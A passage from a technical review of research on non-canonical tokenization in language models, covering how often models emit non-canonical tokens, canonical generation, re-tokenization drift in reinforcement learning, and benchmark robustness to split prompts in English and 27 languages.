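| German | 5.7 / 4.9 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 6.1 / 17.6 |
| Swahili | 10.3 / 18.0 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 18.6 / 37.2 |
| Turkish | 17.0 / 17.0 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 27.6 / 44.4 |

The same model can thus write almost entirely canonical tokens in English but produce non-canonical ones in more than a quarter of its Turkish texts. This fits the earlier finding that the canonical sequence is least dominant for words whose canonical tokenization was rare in the model's training data. Chatzi and colleagues studied only languages in Latin script because, in most others, a token often covers no more than one character, so many strings have only one possible tokenization.

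These figures help reconcile Geh and colleagues' results with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models consistently answer in canonical tokens, even when the prompt is split into random pieces or single characters. The two results are compatible if "consistently" allows for some exceptions. Zheng and colleagues didn't report a rate, but their benchmarks are mostly in English and many call for short answers, so very few non-canonical tokens would be expected. Geh and colleagues' models had no prompt to keep them in English prose, and most of their non-canonical texts were not English prose.

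Zheng and colleagues' result also shows that models do not simply copy the tokenization style of the text they have just read. They suggest this helps accuracy on questions with free-form answers, because the model soon has some canonical text of its own to condition on.

Yet models seem to repeat their own non-canonical splits. When GPT-4o mini split a word non-canonically while translating longer texts into German, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases, returned to the canonical form for all later occurrences in 10%, and mixed the two in 2%. Some of this could be a lasting preference for one split of a particular word rather than copying. But Chatzi and colleagues also show two translations of the same text in which GPT-4o mini wrote "Stabsoffiziere" (staff officers) canonically throughout one and non-canonically throughout the other. That looks more like copying,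 and agrees with Cao and Rimell's finding that when a word is repeated, models favour the exact tokens used earlier.

### Writing "key" and then "board"

Users can also deliberately prompt a model to produce non-canonical output. In another informal test, the experimenter asked Llama 3.2 1B to write two words with nothing between them. Given "key" and "board", it produced "keyboard" eight times, always as [key, board], although "keyboard" is a single token. Over ten such compounds, including "lighthouse" and "overflow", 38 of the 41 correct answers were non-canonical. Several other prompts failed to produce the effect, and the test covered only one small model, so the result shows only that such output is easy to obtain in some cases.

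This probably happens because the prompt contains "key" and "board" as separate tokens, and copying them in order is the most direct way to follow the instruction. To write the word canonically, the model would have to choose the token "keyboard" at the start, which requires some knowledge of how the two tokenizations are related. Copying may also explain why spell checking in English produces so many more non-canonical tokenizations than rephrasing does. The spell-checking prompts contained random wrong letters, which break words into fragments, and a model can reuse the intact fragments when it writes the corrected word.

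### Forcing canonical output

Blocking non-canonical tokens during generation prevents all of this. Chatzi and colleagues, who call this canonical generation, found a way to do it that takes little computation. Their sampler adds a particular kind of random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and ranks the tokens by the result. Taking the top token is equivalent to ordinary sampling. If that token would make the tokenization non-canonical, the sampler moves down the list to the first one that would not. The top token is nearly always acceptable, so the sampler checks very few.

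To test whether the restriction affects quality, they returned to the point where an ordinary output first became non-canonical and generated ten continuations with the restriction and ten without. For German translation, Llama's average quality score was 0.70 with the restriction and 0.72 without it, and Qwen's was 0.71 with it and 0.73 without. On German maths problems, Llama's accuracy was 37% either way, and Qwen's was 62% with the restriction and 63% without. The largest loss was in Portuguese spell checking, where Llama's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

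So the restriction doesn't improve quality and may slightly reduce it. A non-canonical token is evidently not a sign that the model has lost track of what it was writing, since the text that follows is at least as good as the canonical alternative. The "keyboard" case suggests why quality might drop slightly, since a sampler that has already drawn "key" and can't add "board" has to write something other than the intended word.

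The practical argument for canonical generation is that users can be charged different amounts for the same text. Qwen2.5 7B translated a sentence into the same German text twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, so a service that charges per token would bill 7.7% more for the second. Commercial services often don't reveal the tokens but do report how many they charge for. Using these counts, Chatzi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3 Haiku also produced identical answers with different numbers of tokens.

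### Tokenizing the output again

Most software converts a model's output to text and runs the tokenizer again if it needs tokens later. This makes no difference to someone reading the text, but it can matter in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to a problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable. In one variant, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

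If the training system keeps only the text, it may adjust tokens that the model never chose. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING], which the tokenizer turns into [HAV, ING]. The text and its score are unchanged, but the score now applies to the wrong tokens. Trainers can often correct for small differences between the model that wrote an answer and the one they are updating by weighting each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. That doesn't work here because the tokens no longer match.

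The problem is worst for agents because they call tools and continue over many turns, so software repeatedly parses and reassembles the conversation. vLLM lists two other causes of mismatch in these systems. Software may reformat a tool call or even repair errors in it, and the programs used for generation and training may format the conversation differently. Unlike re-tokenization, these usually change the text itself.

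The usual remedy is token-in, token-out, which LMSYS (2026) defines as requiring the trainer to evaluate exactly the tokens that the model read and wrote. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces it to the rule of never re-encoding decoded tokens. The system keeps the sampled tokens in a running list, uses the decoded text only to find out which tool to call, and appends the tool's response as new tokens. A model that wrote [he, llo] therefore trains on those same two tokens.

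The software has to keep the model's original tokens from the start of the conversation. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that if the software re-encodes the first answer before requesting the second, the model writes its second answer after reading the re-encoded version. Restoring the original tokens afterwards would evaluate the second answer under a prompt the model never received.

It is less clear how much harm re-tokenization does. Hugging Face warns that it makes the training signal "completely unreliable", while vLLM links it only to unstable training. To test the effect, Dong and Qin split some tokens of the sampled answers in two and compared the resulting training update with the normal one. When they split about one token in 25, the update of Qwen2.5 0.5B on addition problems changed 0.56 times as much as when they swapped in a different batch of eight answers. The changes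 were also partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run.

The effect on the finished model was harder to detect. In 18 pairs of training runs on maths problems, Dong and Qin split a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 pairs, but the average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned analysis gave an advantage of 2.9 points, with an interval that excludes zero. However, it left out two pairs in which the run with the original tokens had done badly, which favours the original tokens.

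Re-tokenization is also far rarer in real use than in the experiment. The highest rate they measured, 0.08% of tokens, is less than a thirtieth of the lowest rate they tested, and most of the real changes merged tokens, whereas the experiment split them. Re-tokenization alone therefore probably does little harm in English maths. Some of the problems developers report may come from reformatted tool calls, which changed the text in all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed. Their measurements don't cover languages such as Turkish and Swahili, in which models produce non-canonical tokens much more often.

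## Benchmark tests in English

A model that would almost never write "cats" as [c, at, s] might still understand it in a prompt. To find out, researchers give models questions in non-canonical tokens and count the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind in English, with 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. (Base models respond to such prompts very differently.)

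### Twenty benchmarks, three models

Eleven of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. They include ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects). The other nine require the model to write its own answer. They include GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and DROP (questions about a passage in the prompt).

Each model received the prompts in their canonical tokenization, in a random tokenization and as single characters. For the random version, Zheng and colleagues chose uniformly among the possible segmentations of each canonical token. A token with two possible segmentations therefore stays whole half the time, while one with fifty stays whole in only 2% of draws, so longer words nearly always break up.

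Their main measure is retention, which is accuracy under another segmentation as a percentage of accuracy under the canonical one. A model that drops from 80% to 72% has a retention of 90%. These are the averages over all 20 benchmarks, each with equal weight:

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
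| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The Qwen result is evidence against the idea that a model can interpret only the token sequences it trained on. Character-level tokenization breaks up every word of a question, yet Qwen answers nearly as well as it does with standard tokenization. OLMo-2, a model of similar size, loses more than a third of its accuracy.

The results vary a lot between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with canonical, random and character-level tokens, in that order.

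| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 94.4 / 92.2 / 90.8 | 91.3 / 78.7 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 48.4 / 36.4 |
| MMLU | 71.7 / 68.0 / 64.4 | 68.2 / 56.6 / 44.2 | 59.5 / 43.2 / 30.4 |
| Winograd | 72.4 / 55.6 / 45.8 | 74.4 / 65.0 / 61.4 | 72.4 / 63.8 / 53.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 / 81.2 / 78.8 | 82.0 / 70.3 / 66.0 | 73.9 / 50.8 / 38.1 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.2 | 76.6 / 66.8 / 63.0 | 70.0 / 47.8 / 35.2 |
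| DROP | 88.2 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 88.8 / 88.2 / 83.8 | 77.0 / 71.4 / 69.4 |

Small differences between these benchmark scores may be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used 500 MMLU questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points.

All three models lost less on DROP than on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that DROP supplies the facts in a passage, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to recall them, and a name split into unfamiliar tokens may be a poor cue for recall. This can't fully explain the difference, because BoolQ also supplies a passage, with a yes-or-no question about it, and Llama lost 19 points there with random tokens, its largest loss on any of the 20 benchmarks under that condition.

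The models' usual order of robustness is reversed on Winograd, whose questions ask which of two things a pronoun refers to. Qwen, otherwise the most robust of the three, loses 27 points with character-level tokenization, while Llama loses 13. A model can often answer a science question from a few key words, but these rarely settle what "it" refers to. This might explain why Winograd is hard for Qwen in this form, but not why the other two models lose less.

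### The effect of finer splits

Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they split the prompts. They used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges, at nine rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped the results by length ratio. Retention generally fell as the ratio rose.

They tested this trend with Kendall's tau, which counts how often, across all pairs of groups, the one with the longer token sequences also has the lower retention. The result was p = 0.003, so a trend this consistent would appear about three times in a thousand if length and retention were unrelated. Six groups in perfectly descending order would give p = 2/720, also about 0.003. The test uses only the order of the groups, so it doesn't measure how steep the decline is.

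One would expect a gradual decline if training on typos and rare words carries over to non-canonical tokens. But the length ratio combines several changes. As it rises, more words are broken, each broken word has more pieces, and the model has more tokens to process.

Ghosh and Jyothi sampled non-canonical segmentations that were 1.00 to 1.05 times as long as the canonical ones. Accuracy on English ARC questions was 87.9%, compared with 88.0% for canonical tokens. In many other languages, accuracy fell even at matched length. The English result suggests that moving a few token boundaries does almost no harm by itself. It is weak evidence about heavier changes, because a segmentation so close to the canonical length probably leaves most words intact.

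### Correcting for guesses

Retention is a seriously flawed measure for multiple-choice tests because its baseline is zero, whereas a model guessing at random would get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

With character-level tokens, OLMo-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge falls from 77.0% to 32.4%, a retention of 42%. That sounds as if nearly half of its ability survives. Guessing would give 25%, however, so OLMo-2 was 52 points above chance with canonical tokens and is only 7.4 points above it with characters. About 14% of its above-chance performance is left. In general, if a is the canonical accuracy, a′ the accuracy under the other segmentation and c the accuracy of guessing, then

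corrected retention = (a′ − c) / (a − c)

The distortion is worse on tests with two answer options. A model that scores 72.4% on Winograd and then loses all ability to read would still have a retention of 69% by guessing.

The correction lowers the averages considerably for ten of the eleven multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Random, uncorrected | Random, corrected | Characters, uncorrected | Characters, corrected |
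|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 84% | 89% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 70% | 75% | 56% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 70% | 47% | 56% | 21% |

The models rank in the same order, but the gaps between them are much larger. Qwen still handles most questions when they are split into single characters, Llama keeps a little over half of its above-chance performance, and OLMo-2 keeps about a fifth. The general claim that instruction-tuned models are robust to character-level input fits only Qwen well.

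The eleventh benchmark is Winogrande, a larger and harder version of Winograd. Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical tokens, below the 50% expected from guessing. Since it showed no skill at the task with canonical tokens, its 90% retention with random tokens does not show that it kept any, and the corrected formula would divide by a negative number.

Ghosh and Jyothi had a similar problem with a small model, Qwen3 4B. It scored 25.9% with canonical tokens on Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual test with four options, and its score rose by more than a quarter in relative terms when they split the prompts at random. They attributed this to the model's failure to follow the instruction to answer with a letter. Any retention figure is nearly meaningless when the canonical score is this close to chance, which is 25%.

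The correction can be wrong because it assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it can't interpret the question. If the model outputs something that isn't an option, its score can fall below chance. This may have happened to Qwen on Winograd, where a score of 45.8% gives a corrected retention of −19%. Without Winograd, Qwen's corrected average for characters would be 85% instead of 75%. The correction can also overstate retention. If "yes" is the right answer to more than half of the BoolQ questions, a model that always answers yes scores above 50% regardless of the question. OLMo-2 appears to do best on BoolQ, with a corrected retention of 56% for characters.

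### Why free answers hold up better

All three models had higher retention on the nine short-answer benchmarks than on the multiple-choice ones. When the text was split into characters, the averages were 92.7% against 89.2% for Qwen, 82.7% against 76.8% for Llama, and 65.4% against 59.2% for OLMo-2. Random guesses are almost never right on short-answer questions, so those figures need little or no correction for guessing. Correcting the multiple-choice figures therefore widens the gap, to roughly 65% against 21% for OLMo-2.

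The difference may come from the canonical tokens that the model writes, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, but the two kinds of test also had different instructions. The system prompt for multiple-choice questions required the model to return only the answer, without reasoning or explanation. The prompt for the other tests only described the model as a helpful assistant. The model could therefore restate a GSM8K problem and work through it step by step, but on ARC it had to answer immediately after reading the fragmented question. The extra steps might help even if the tokens in them were not canonical.

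Asking the same questions in both formats, and letting the model reason in both, could separate these explanations. The existing comparison uses different questions for each format, so the choice of benchmarks may also affect the results. Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite pattern across 27 languages: performance fell more on short-answer tests than on multiple-choice ones.

### Writing code from split prompts

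Jain, Day and Can's *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) looked at longer outputs, including computer programs. Its main code benchmark was HumanEval, which has 164 small programming problems. The model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. Automatic tests check whether the program works.

They split tokens the same way as Zheng and colleagues, but split each one only with a set probability, from 0.2 to 1. They drew 30 segmentations of each prompt at each probability. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between its answers to a prompt came from the segmentation. For OLMo-2 7B, failures became more common as the probability of splitting rose, and performance fell more on HumanEval than on GSM8K.

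Their main measure is the chance that at least one of k segmentations of a prompt leads to a correct answer. This chance rises with k even when most segmentations fail. If three out of ten segmentations of a problem work, one picked at random succeeds 30% of the time, but five different ones include at least one success 92% of the time. On a four-option test, ten blind guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading such scores on MMLU as better reasoning. The value at k = 1, which is average accuracy, is the informative one for robustness.

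Jain and colleagues also compared split tokens with typos, made by doubling a letter or replacing it with its neighbour on the keyboard. OLMo-2 solved more HumanEval problems from prompts with typos than from correctly spelled prompts in non-canonical tokens. The researchers interpret this as a sign that typos produce more varied attempts. But the advantage appears even with a single attempt (k = 1), where variety can't help, so typos probably just hurt performance less. Models have seen many typos in training, and a typo disturbs only one word. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the researchers put typos only in the description, not in the surrounding code, and don't report the same restriction for the split tokens.

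### Model size

Zheng and colleagues observed that the model with the highest canonical accuracy also had the highest retention, and the least accurate model had the lowest. Three models are too few to establish a rule, particularly when each comes from a different developer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models of several sizes from the same families on ARC-Easy with character-level input in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. The last column applies the correction for guessing.

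| Model | Canonical accuracy | Points lost with characters | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 24.5 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | 6.7 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 33.7 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5% | 58.4 | 0% |

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models lose far less accuracy. The smallest Qwen model answers nine out of ten questions correctly in canonical tokens, so coping well with characters takes a much larger model than answering the questions does. The Qwen 7B result replicates Zheng and colleagues' test of the same model, in which it lost 3.6 points.

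Across model families, size doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses. Mistral 7B is more than twice the size of Qwen2.5 3B, but its accuracy drops to 25.1%, which is what guessing would give. Canonical accuracy isn't a reliable predictor either. In Zheng and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.3% on ARC-Easy with canonical tokenization, about the same as Qwen2.5 3B here, but it lost 21.5 points with character-level tokenization, over three times as many as Qwen2.5 3B.

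Yang and colleagues looked for an architectural reason for the differences in robustness and ruled out two candidates. The first was tied embeddings, where a model uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them. The two smaller Qwen models have tied embeddings and the 7B model doesn't, yet robustness increases steadily across all three. The second was Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each layer can attend and gave no visible benefit. Within a family, the more robust models rebuild words from their letters more fully in the early layers, but this doesn't explain the differences between families. Mistral and Qwen 7B are broadly similar on this measure, even though Mistral loses 58 points and Qwen 7B loses 2.

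Differences in training data are an obvious possible explanation. Qwen's training text might contain more typos, spelled-out words or code, or its developers might have trained it for longer. Nobody has tested this, and a proper test would be expensive because it would require training otherwise identical models on different data.

Tests of larger models are scarce. Ghosh and Jyothi compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on short-answer tests, averaging over several languages. With random tokenization, the 4B model lost 21.1% of its canonical score on maths problems, the 8B model 19.9% and the 14B model 16.2%. On questions about a passage, the losses were 14.6%, 12.0% and 10.8%. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that most of the benefit of size comes between 4B and 8B. This holds for the passage questions, but on the maths problems the loss shrank more between 8B and 14B.

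Jain and colleagues included Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in any of these English tests. On HumanEval, the gap between canonical and split prompts was considerably larger for the Gemma models than for Qwen3 8B, which scored nearly the same on both. A model can therefore be less robust than a much smaller one from another family.

Related work gives further reason not to assume that larger models will be more robust. *TokSuite* (2025) tests Llama-style models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on text whose content or appearance has been changed, for example by adding noise. Canonical accuracy rose from 78% to 87% to 93% as size increased, but robustness hardly changed, except for a modest improvement on noisy text. Because these tests changed the text itself, the results may not carry over to different tokenizations of unchanged text.

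Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied prompts that end in the middle of a token. The models they tested chose the right next token 60% to 96% less often than with a normal prompt, and larger models did no better than smaller ones or did worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to larger models having learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text. This needn't conflict with the ARC-Easy results, because a model that has learned those patterns well will rarely write an unusual token sequence but may still be good at reading one.

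### Models that outsiders can't test

All the models in these English tests have downloadable weights, so researchers can feed token numbers directly into them. Companies that offer a model only as an online service usually accept text and run the tokenizer themselves, so a caller who sends "the" cannot make the model receive [t, he]. Putting spaces or hyphens between the letters would split the word, but it also changes the text, and models have seen words written that way in training. The developers of these models could easily run the test themselves.

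The evidence therefore doesn't cover the strongest commercial models or the largest open ones, though researchers with enough computing power could test the open ones. If all these models follow the trend within the Qwen family, they should lose very little on ARC-Easy. A harder benchmark would be more informative, because a model that finds the questions easy can misread part of a prompt and still answer correctly. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 2.3 points on ARC-Easy but 9.1 on a set of common-sense questions.

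## Tests in 27 languages

English is probably the easiest language for these tests, because both tokenizers and models train on more English than any other language. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages, including German, Russian, Chinese, Basque and Swahili, with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave each model the questions in canonical tokens, as single characters, and in segmentations drawn uniformly from T(x), averaging results for the random segmentations over five seeds. They re-segmented the whole user prompt, including the instruction and the answer options, but not the system prompt.

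Four of the six tasks are multiple-choice: Global-MMLU-Lite, Belebele, and translated versions of ARC and HellaSwag. Each Belebele question is about a short passage. The other two tasks require a short answer. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems and professional translations of them into ten languages. In *MLQA*, Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) collected questions in seven languages, and the model has to extract each answer from a passage.

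The table gives the loss as a percentage of the canonical score (100 minus retention), with random tokenization first and character-level tokenization second.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 27.5 / 48.7 | 19.9 / 21.9 | 7.9 / 17.6 |
| MLQA | 24.4 / 41.4 | 12.0 / 13.6 | 14.7 / 15.7 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 20.4 / 35.0 | 9.0 / 13.7 | 9.8 / 18.7 |
| ARC | 24.3 / 41.2 | 8.5 / 16.0 | 9.9 / 26.7 |
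| HellaSwag | 25.8 / 43.8 | 12.2 / 21.1 | 10.0 / 27.3 |
| Belebele | 20.2 / 35.6 | 6.7 / 10.4 | 7.4 / 19.6 |
| Average | 23.8 / 41.0 | 11.4 / 16.1 | 9.9 / 20.9 |

With character-level tokens, Llama lost 41% of its score in the 27-language tests, about twice the 21% it lost in Zheng and colleagues' English tests. The benchmarks differ, but the maths problems come from the same source, and Llama lost 20% of its score on GSM8K in English and 49% on the multilingual MGSM. Part of the reason may be that Llama's developers did not prepare it for most of these languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists eight supported languages, so 19 of the 27 are not officially supported.

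Gemma performs slightly better than Qwen with random tokenization but worse with character-level tokenization. This may be partly because Gemma's canonical tokens are much longer than Qwen's in some scripts, so splitting text into single characters changes its input more.

### Which languages lose most

Ghosh and Jyothi also sorted random segmentations of the ARC questions by length ratio to see how quickly accuracy fell as the pieces became smaller. Qwen stayed close to its canonical accuracy in English at every ratio and was nearly as stable in French, Portuguese and Russian, but it lost more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma lost little accuracy in English, Spanish, German, French and Russian under moderate splitting, but its accuracy collapsed in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque at high ratios. Llama's accuracy fell fastest, with large losses even in German, French and Portuguese.

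They take this as a sign that robustness depends on how much of a language the model saw in training. Basque fits that explanation well, but Dutch and Swedish fit it less well because both have plenty of text on the web and are close relatives of English and German. Qwen's canonical accuracy is almost the same in Dutch (79.9%) as in French (80.9%).

### Tokens per word

Another candidate is the fragmentation rate, the average number of tokens per word. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, measured it on FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. Llama 3's tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per word in English and 3.76 in Nepali. For Qwen2.5, the figures are 1.26 and 6.57.

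Ghosh and Jyothi tested the connection with a logistic regression on the ARC questions. It predicts the probability P that the model answers a question correctly in non-canonical tokens:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂F

C is 1 if the model answered the question correctly in canonical tokens and 0 otherwise, and F is the question's canonical fragmentation rate. These are the coefficients for four languages:

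| Language | β₁ (canonical answer correct) | β₂ (fragmentation rate) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.42 | −1.11 |
| Chinese | 4.72 | −0.97 |
| Italian | 2.69 | −0.15 |
| Basque | 2.21 | −0.14 |

In English, an extra 0.2 tokens per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.22), or 0.8, which would lower a 90% chance of success to 88%. In Basque, the same increase would lower it only to 89.7%.

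From this and the comparisons between languages, Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that languages with higher fragmentation are more sensitive to non-canonical tokenization. But each regression compares questions within one language, so it can't show why Basque does worse than English. Even within a language, the cause is uncertain, because questions with more tokens per word contain rarer words, which may make them harder to begin with. The only control for difficulty is a crude one, whether the model's single answer to the question in canonical tokens was right.

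Tokens per word is also a doubtful measure for languages that don't put spaces between words, so the Chinese coefficient depends on what counts as a word. Regmi and colleagues leave the measure undefined for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that it can't distinguish splits that a language requires from poor use of the vocabulary.

### The languages left out

Ghosh and Jyothi excluded nine languages from the main analysis: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so few other segmentations are possible. An average Gujarati sentence has only about 13 segmentations under Qwen's vocabulary, but about 10^60 under Gemma's.

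For most of these languages, the cause is a rule in the pre-tokenizer. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer defines a word as a run of letters. In scripts such as Devanagari, which Nepali and Hindi use, a vowel after a consonant is usually a sign attached to it, and Unicode classifies these signs as marks, not letters. The pre-tokenizer therefore cuts the word at every vowel sign, and BPE can't merge across the cuts. Regmi and colleagues raised the share of Nepali in a tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, and the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. Allowing marks inside words reduced that number from 4.78 to 1.58.

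Qwen3 still has the letters-only rule, but Qwen3.5 accepts marks, so repeating the tests with Qwen3.5 could allow these languages to be included. The Armenian alphabet has no such vowel signs, so Armenian needs another explanation. The tokenizer's training text may have contained too little of it. The rule also breaks up Hindi and Thai, which stayed in the main analysis, so the included and excluded languages differ in degree.

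Ghosh and Jyothi report separate ARC results for seven of the nine languages. With character-level tokens, Qwen lost an average of 4.1 points and Gemma lost 13.0. Qwen's canonical scores in some of these languages are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so losses that Ghosh and Jyothi describe as minor can be a large share of its above-chance performance. In Malayalam, random tokenization lowered Qwen's score from 38.8% to 33.1%, about 40% of the amount by which it had exceeded chance.

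The exclusion makes the comparison between models fairer, but it removes the languages in which Qwen's tokenizer does worst. Any link between fragmentation and sensitivity is therefore measured over only part of the range of fragmentation, and it cannot hold for text that is already split as far as possible. The main averages probably also understate Gemma's sensitivity, because random tokenization lowered its ARC score by an average of 14% in the seven excluded languages, compared with 9.9% in the main analysis.

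### Matching the length

Non-canonical input is usually longer, and the extra length might be what hurts. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the ARC test with segmentations whose length ratio was between 0.95 and 1.05. The model was evidently Qwen3 8B, since the canonical scores have exactly the same average. These are some of the results for ratios from 1.00 to 1.05:

| Language | Canonical | Non-canonical, nearly equal length | Difference in points |
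|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% | +0.4 |
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% | −0.1 |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% | −1.5 |
| Dutch | 79.9% | 76.8% | −3.1 |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% | −4.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% | −5.3 |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% | −7.8 |

With at most 5% more tokens, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points over 24 languages, compared with 6.5 points for uniform draws. Ghosh and Jyothi write that the gap largely persists, but on average less than half of it remained. Hungarian still lost almost eight points, so longer input can't be the whole cause.

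The other 3.7 points are not necessarily due to length, because finer segmentations also break up more words. Adding irrelevant but canonically tokenized text to the prompt would better isolate the effect of length.

The results for ratios below 1 are less informative. Only 12 languages have such results, and few questions have a segmentation shorter than the canonical one, so the scores probably come from small subsets. Serbian's 81.25%, for example, could come from 13 correct answers out of 16.

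The differences between languages may come from words whose tokenization can change without adding tokens. Most common English words are single tokens, so they can't be split without adding tokens. Hungarian words often have several suffixes and take up several tokens, so the token boundaries can move while the number of tokens stays the same. At the same length ratio, a Hungarian question could therefore contain many more unfamiliar tokens than an English one. If so, fragmentation would matter partly because it lets a randomly drawn tokenization change more of the text.

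### Vocabulary, training data and script

Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they can't separate the possible causes of the differences between languages. A language with little training data gets few tokens of its own, so its words break into more pieces, and the model is also trained less on those words. *The Token Tax* (2025) has the same problem with ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, significantly in 24 of them, but the languages with more tokens per word also tended to have less training data.

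The effect of script is easier to assess, because Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language and the test used Cyrillic for Serbian and Latin for Croatian. With canonical tokenization, Qwen scored 77.6% in Serbian and 77.3% in Croatian, and the length-matched segmentations lowered these scores by 2.6 and 3.1 points. Script made little difference for this pair, but both scripts are alphabets, so the result may not extend to other kinds of script.

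There is also some evidence that high fragmentation doesn't have to make a model fragile. *TokSuite* compares models with different tokenizers, though its tests alter the text instead of its tokenization. The model with the smallest average loss, 17%, had a 32,000-token vocabulary that came only from English text. A model that reads bytes, and so has the most tokens per word, also did better than most.

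A direct test would need models that differ only in how they split one language. Regmi and colleagues have trained small models of this kind for Nepali, with and without the cuts at vowel signs, but they measured only how well the models predict text. Giving both models non-canonical input would show how much fragmentation matters when the training text is the same.

### Finding translations

Benchmark scores depend on whether a model follows instructions and writes its answer in the right format, so Ghosh and Jyothi added a test that needs no written answer. They ran FLORES-200 sentences through each model and used the final hidden state of the last token as the sentence's embedding, a vector that represents the whole sentence. For each sentence, they found the closest embedding in another language by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, and counted how often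 it belonged to the correct translation.

All three models found the most translations with canonical tokens. Qwen was again the most robust, and Gemma did worst overall despite its high benchmark scores. The major European languages had the best results with canonical tokens and the largest losses with non-canonical ones. This is partly expected, because a language with poor canonical retrieval has little to lose. Yoruba, which was not among the 27 benchmark languages, did badly under every tokenization.

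Chinese, Japanese and Korean lost less than most other languages when the sentences were split into characters. A canonical token in these languages often covers only one or two characters, so the split changes the model's usual input less. A Chinese character also carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, and a Korean one represents a whole syllable. Zheng and colleagues found similar robustness on Chinese benchmarks, where character-level tokens lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 77.8% to 74.2% on a Chinese version of MMLU and from 78.8% to 76.8% on maths problems.

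Thai was the most sensitive language in all three models. Like Chinese and Japanese, it has no spaces between words, so the lack of spaces can't explain why those two languages are less sensitive. Thai characters are mostly single consonants and vowels, so splitting a Thai word into characters is more like spelling out an English word.

Ghosh and Jyothi describe retrieval as a purely semantic task, but the choice of embedding makes the result hard to interpret. A language model uses its last hidden state to predict the next token, and ordinary training doesn't make that vector a good summary of the sentence. Jain and colleagues measured how far non-canonical tokenization moves the last token's hidden state in OLMo-2 7B. As pretraining went on, the average shift shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the final one. Some of the growth may reflect scale, since only a normalisation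 step separates the final layer from the one before it. Still, embeddings from a middle layer might have matched translations better, so poor retrieval doesn't show that the model has lost the sentence's meaning.

### Three sizes of Qwen3

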